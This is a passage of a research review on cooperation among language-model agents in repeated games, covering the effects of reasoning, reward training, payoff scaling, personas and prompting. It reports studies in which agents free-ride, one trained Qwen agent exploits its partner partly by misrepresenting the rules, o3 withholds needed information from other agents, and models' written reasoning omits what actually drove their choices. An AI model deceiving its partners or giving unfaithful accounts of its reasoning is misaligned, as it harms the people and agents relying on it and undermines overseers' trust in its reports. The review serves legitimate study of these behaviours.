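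In a ten-round version, groups of four o1 agents cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740 points on average, while groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually gave less. Li and Shirado hid the number of rounds to avoid end effects, so this decline isn't unravelling. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar contrast in another repeated common-fund game, where ordinary models kept cooperating and reasoning models either cooperated less over time or cooperated inconsistently.

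### Switching reasoning on in the same model

Affonso tested two models with thinking off and on in games with a known horizon. Thinking made little difference to how often either model cooperated overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time in one setting and 39.8% in the other, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. These averages could miss a change in the last round.

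Qwen3 8B reacted very differently in Bin Tareaf's experiment, where it always cooperated by default but almost never did when asked to reason step by step. The effect of reasoning evidently depends on the model, and perhaps on how the experimenter induces it.

It may also depend on what the model is reasoning about. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the prompt states how similar the two players are. Gemini played largely the same way at four levels of reasoning effort, but as similarity changed, it switched between defection and cooperation gradually at low effort and very sharply at high effort. A model that compared the stated similarity with a threshold, like the 5/7 derived earlier for near-copies, would behave this way if extra effort made the comparison more precise.

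Reasoning can also undermine cooperation that would be in an agent's own interest. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. They prompted the models to seek the highest long-term reward and told them there was a 99% chance of another round, far above the minimum at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation with the standard payoffs. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models saw more of the history. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw the last 2 rounds, but in 20.6% when it saw the last 80.

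Cooperation often declined less when the models chose without writing out their reasoning. Liu and colleagues also replaced the visible history with invented cooperative records of the same length, which restored much of the cooperation. The models seem to have reasoned mainly about old defections, and a longer history contained more of them. An experimenter who saw only the falling cooperation might mistake it for strategic sophistication, although these agents were giving up points.

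Newer reasoning models often cooperate, but how often depends on their partner. The three that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones.

### How a learner discovers the last round

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to higher rewards. An independent learner treats its partner as part of the environment and does not account for the fact that the partner is learning too.

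Zhu and colleagues express backward induction in the terms such learners use. The value of a round is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on. In the last round of their donation game, giving only reduces the agent's reward. In each earlier round, the agent's choice doesn't change the value of the next round, so it does best by never giving.

A learner can reach the same result through experience. Suppose two learners repeatedly play ten-round games with the standard payoffs and have come to cooperate, but both defect for the rest of a game once either has defected. Defecting always earns more in round 10, so both gradually learn to defect there. In round 9, as in GPT-5's ten-round games, waiting to defect is better only if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate in round 10. Once both learners defect in round 10 more than half the time, they start learning to defect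 in round 9 too. The same condition applies in round 8 and every earlier round, so defection spreads backwards one round at a time.

But this can happen only if the learners can tell round 10 from round 5. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) studies learners with memory-one strategies, which depend only on the moves in the previous round. Such a learner must respond to mutual cooperation the same way whenever it occurs. If it sometimes defects against a partner who plays grim trigger, the first defection could come in any round. In a ten-round game, defecting in a randomly chosen round gains 2 points immediately and loses 9 on average in later rounds.

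Showing the same learner how many rounds remain lets it identify the last round, the only one where defecting can't be punished later. Language models may not need this information, because a model that sees the full history can count the rounds and, if all its training games have the same length, learn when they end.

Independent learners can also end up defecting without cooperation unravelling backward from the last round. If neither learner punishes defection yet, defecting earns more in every round, and both may learn to defect in every round before they learn to reciprocate. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* explains the underlying problem, which is that standard reinforcement learning assumes a stable environment, while a partner who is also learning keeps changing. The final behavior looks the same as the backward induction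 solution, so researchers need to record which rounds changed first to tell the two processes apart.

### Training language models on repeated games

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximize their own rewards. The models played copies of themselves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels and in two games about dividing items. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started out partly cooperative and ended up defecting.

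The training games had a fixed length, but unravelling from the known end probably wasn't the cause, since Piche and colleagues found no difference when they made the length random. Training the models on their own rewards removed whatever disposition to cooperate they had from earlier training.

Another training method, Advantage Alignment, preserved cooperation. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a move if it brought the agent more reward than usual. Advantage Alignment adds a term based on how the move affected the partner. This term strengthens moves that help the partner when the agent has recently done well, and moves that hurt the partner when the agent has done badly. Qwen 2.5 7B learned a strategy much like tit-for-tat this way and averaged 2.96 points per round against itself, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. However, 2 of 8 training runs still ended in greedy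 play.

If mutual cooperation brings 3 points and mutual defection 1, two agents who defect together in one round in 50 average 2.96. So these agents, who also averaged 2.96, can't have learned to defect together in the last round unless the games lasted at least about 50 rounds. The extra term in the training formula may explain this. It depends on how the agent did in earlier rounds, so it still favors returning cooperation in the last round, when doing so can't bring any later reward. Training on rewards can therefore produce something like a cooperative norm if the method builds in reciprocity.

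What an agent learns also depends on what its partner tolerates. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, in a game where the players could talk before dividing coins. The Qwen agent learned to exploit its partner, partly by misrepresenting the rules. It learned to cooperate when they used the same procedure against a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment.

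Training on rewards doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to protect itself. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) pairs an ordinary learner with a "shaper", an agent trained to influence how its partner learns. When the trained pair played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas, the ordinary learner averaged 0.1 points per round, although it could have earned more by always defecting.

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to imitate forward-looking reasoning collected from a common-fund game, instead of training it on rewards. With 80 past rounds in view, the model's cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points in four games, three of which were not part of the training. This supports the idea that the model had been defecting because it did not look ahead.

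But 98% of the selected reasoning ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned only to follow such reasoning with a cooperative move. Games with a known number of rounds would help to distinguish these explanations. A self-interested model that had learned to look ahead should cooperate early and defect in the last round, while one that had learned only to follow such reasoning with cooperation should cooperate in the last round too.

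### Why optimistic reasoning can survive

Evolutionary models treat learning as the spread of successful strategies through a population. In Saponara and colleagues' 2025 centipede model, players who tended to err towards stopping later did best, and those who stopped immediately never displaced them.

An optimistic error sometimes let both players reach a much larger sum. Saponara and colleagues also found a stable mixture in which 60% of players used one step of optimistic reasoning, while 40% did not reason about their partner and held out for the highest payoff in the game. In longer games, optimism succeeded over a wider range of error rates.

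An earlier model by David Rand and Martin Nowak gave the opposite result. Its players followed fixed strategies without errors in reasoning, and under strong selection the strategy of taking at once eventually won. So whether a population reaches the backward induction solution can depend on how its members reason, even when only payoffs decide what spreads.

The centipede result may not apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this version of the centipede game, the sum doubles at every move, so the payoff from reaching a late move is very large. In the prisoner's dilemma, another round of mutual cooperation adds only 3 points, however late it comes, so players have less to gain from misplaced optimism.

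### Multiplying the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't affect an agent that wants only points, or one whose norm gives a fixed weight to the partner's loss. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tests this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma presented as a police interrogation. The models had to minimize penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the researchers multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Each prompt also gave the model a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

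The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points more each model cooperated as a "cooperative" agent than as a "selfish" one.

| | Lowest and highest cooperation | Persona effect, factors up to 0.1 | Persona effect, factors from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37%, 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44%, 68% | −14 | +2 |
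| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68%, 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40%, 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative as the penalties grew. If these models had been choosing noisily or ignoring small gains, they should have become less cooperative. Qwen did become slightly less cooperative, but mostly between factors of 0.1 and 1.

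The largest changes came at the low end of the scale, where the penalties are mostly fractions. The models may have been responding to how the numbers were written, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of its notation. A cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs may not hold for the same game with payoffs in different units.

The effect of scale also varied with the language of the prompt. Within each model, it was about twice as large in some of the five languages as in others, and it was largest in English for four of the five models. But we can't attribute these differences to language or culture, because the prompts were not exact translations. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties and then told the model to maximize its reward. For a model that treated the penalties as rewards, cooperating would bring 10 against a defector,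 while defecting would bring 6. Against a cooperator, cooperating would bring 2 and defecting 0. Cooperation would then be the better choice in every round.

### When one sentence reverses play

With the smallest payoffs, all five models cooperated more when the prompt gave them a selfish persona. Qwen and Grok did so at larger payoffs too. The interrogation story may be the reason, since a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police. But that wouldn't explain why the effect reversed in Claude and Gemini when the payoffs grew.

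A model may have learned a norm of cooperation and still set it aside when an instruction to maximize points gives it a new goal. This could explain why three of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested switched to almost constant defection after such an instruction. But a model that cooperates less when told to be cooperative has probably not connected the word "cooperative" with the move that helps its partner, in which case its cooperation under other prompts is weak evidence of a norm. The effect of payoff size is also a problem for the view that cooperation is a learned norm, because no ordinary norm of cooperation depends on the units of the payoffs.

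Personas can work as intended in other settings. In the ten-round games in *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of agents with cooperative personas cooperated fully from the start. When a cooperative agent was paired with a selfish one, last-round cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was markedly higher if the agents exchanged messages in ordinary language instead of numerical signals. These messages don't change the payoffs, but they may make an agent more confident that its partner will cooperate. That matters to an agent that cooperates if it expects its partner to, but not to one that only maximizes its own points.

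Wording can also affect agents that seem to reason from similarity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports less cooperation when the prompt stressed the players' differences instead of their similarities. Claude, which had played inconsistently, defected consistently when the prompt stressed differences. An agent that reasons from similarity should respond to how alike the players are, regardless of which the prompt stresses.

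### When a hint restores foresight

A hint that adds no information about the game can help to identify limited reasoning. *SODE* used a reminder that the best move for one round may not bring the highest total. The reminder made Qwen3 8B distinguish more sharply between generous and extortionate partners, which suggests that the model could take later rounds into account but hadn't been doing so. If the reminder had only been a cue to be nice, it should have raised cooperation with both kinds of partner.

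A stricter test would use the same hint in a ten-round game with a known end. Better foresight should make a self-interested agent cooperate more in early rounds with a reciprocating partner, but not in round 10. A general cue to cooperate should increase cooperation in round 10 as well.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* shows how such interventions can separate inability from unwillingness, in a game where agents lose nothing by helping. Ten agents needed information from one another to complete tasks, and the prompt told them to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a program that played perfectly, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. When the software answered every request for information automatically, o3 reached 95%. When the software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. So o3 could do the work but often failed to share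 information.

Explicit instructions about when to ask, share and submit roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble with the task itself. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had withheld information.

Researchers could use the same approach to study why models cooperate in the last round. If a model starts to defect once the prompt explains that no rounds follow round 10, it had probably failed to account for the game ending. If it still cooperates after the explanation but defects when the gain from defecting is larger, its choice probably depends on something besides its own points, such as the partner's loss.

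### Why comparisons between companies leave the cause open

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which the prompt gave the chance that a match would end after each round. They found persistent "strategic fingerprints". Google's models exploited cooperative partners, OpenAI's were highly cooperative, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving.

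These fingerprints don't predict how the companies' later models behave in games with a known end. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 defected in every last round with generous partners, while Gemini 3's last move depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. The two experiments used different games, however.

In Affonso's data, the company that made a model explains more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models cooperate consistently because of constitutional AI, which trains a model using a written set of principles. But Anthropic's models also differ from others in their training text, human feedback and size, and Affonso accepts that the data can't identify the cause. Experimental settings also differed between companies in one study, where Payne and Alloui-Cros set the temperature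 of the newer OpenAI models to 0.7 and left Google's models at their default.

The models' written reasoning can't reliably show their motives either. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) describes cases where a fact about the other party changed a model's choices, but the model's written reasoning did not clearly point to that fact. The paper recommends inferring motives from how choices change when the facts change, as well as from the written reasoning, especially for closed models, which provide only summaries of their reasoning.

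De Melo and colleagues call for experiments that vary the amount of reasoning within one fixed model. To study training in a similar way, researchers could save a model before and after each training stage and have every version play the same ten-round games. If last-round cooperation is already common after the model has learned to predict human writing, the norm or habit of cooperating probably comes from that text. If it appears only after training on human preferences, that stage is the more likely source. Outside researchers can do this only for models whose developers release the intermediate versions.
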